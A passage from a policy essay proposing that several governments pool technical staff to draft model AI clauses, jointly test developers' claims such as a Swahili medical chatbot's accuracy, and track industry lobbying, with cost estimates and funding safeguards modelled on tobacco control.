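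Training from AI companies is the easiest to get, and officials need it for products they will use, but it is a poor way to learn how to regulate those products because the company chooses which failures to mention. South Africa's communications department is working with the National School of Government, which trains civil servants, on guidance about using AI. A public college like that could also teach officials who draft AI rules how to question a developer's test results, with company staff as guest speakers.

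Conferences that companies host raise a similar issue. In July 2026 Khusela Sangoni-Diko, who chairs the parliamentary committee overseeing South Africa's AI policy, gave the main speech at a symposium held by the technology investor Naspers and its subsidiary Prosus. She argued that governance gives a country an advantage in AI and should not be seen as a constraint on innovation (Mzekandaba, 2026, *Parly chairperson touts ‘adaptive’ regulatory regime*). She clearly wasn't there to repeat the usual industry line, but the hosts chose who else attended. Legislators who go to such events should also go to some that companies don't organise.

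### What a regional pool could do

Ten ministries with one engineer each could together support a team that none of them could afford alone. No such team seems to exist for AI, so the argument for one relies mostly on evidence from tobacco and on reasoning about costs.

The team could start by writing model clauses. It might offer two versions of a clause requiring tests of lending software, one for countries whose central bank can run the tests and one for countries that must rely on outside auditors. Each would come with notes on what it costs to enforce and how courts elsewhere have interpreted similar wording. Ministries would have to adapt the clauses to their own legal systems, but lawyers can adapt a good clause much faster than they can write one. Shared definitions would also help small software firms sell in neighbouring countries.

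The team could also review companies' claims for several governments at once. Suppose a developer tells Kenya, Tanzania and Uganda that its medical chatbot is as accurate in Swahili as in English. Each ministry would otherwise have to find doctors, write test questions and pay for the trial. One team could build the test once, rerun it whenever the developer updates the model, and give all three governments the same answer. It would also notice if the developer had told Kenya that an audit was impossible and Uganda that it would take a month.

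Companies might reasonably object that a regional body could leak their confidential files, but one secure office is easier to protect than ten. Each country's AI law would have to let its ministry share what companies submit. Otherwise, a company could challenge the first exchange of documents in court.

The third job, monitoring lobbying across countries, should probably go to a university or a civil society network. Trade groups such as ALAI work across borders, while each government sees only the letters it receives. A shared monitor could compare these letters and check a company's claim that a neighbouring country has promised lighter rules. But a team that answers to governments would find it awkward to report that a member's trade minister had met a cloud company in private. SEATCA could criticise governments because it did not belong to them. Governments that compete for data centres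 may refuse to share their negotiations with either a government team or an independent group, so the monitor would have to begin with public records, using lobbying registers and access to information requests.

The cost is modest compared with the tobacco grants. Ten staff at an average of $70,000 would cost $700,000 a year, and another $500,000 might cover computing, translation, travel and legal advice. The total would be $1.2 million a year, or $120,000 for each of ten governments. That is slightly less than SEATCA received each year from its first Gates grant, and close to what Google gave Rosman's institute in 2025. Good engineers may cost more than $70,000, and monitoring lobbying would need a separate budget.

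Governments often pay their dues to regional bodies late, so a donor would probably have to cover the first few years. The founding agreement could bar money from AI and cloud companies, cap any single donor's share at a quarter of the funding, and raise members' contributions each year. A pool that broke these limits might still do good work, but its members would again depend on advice funded by others.

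The team's mandate matters as much as its funding. The good governance centre in Bangkok is backed by a treaty, but no AI treaty has a clause like Article 5.3. A memorandum between ministries would be enough to start, provided it let the team publish its reviews without each government's permission and left every country free to reject them. An AI company would have the same reason to court a team advising ten governments as tobacco companies had to place consultants inside WHO. Publishing the reviews protects the team from this influence, because a university in any of the ten countries can then repeat the Swahili test.
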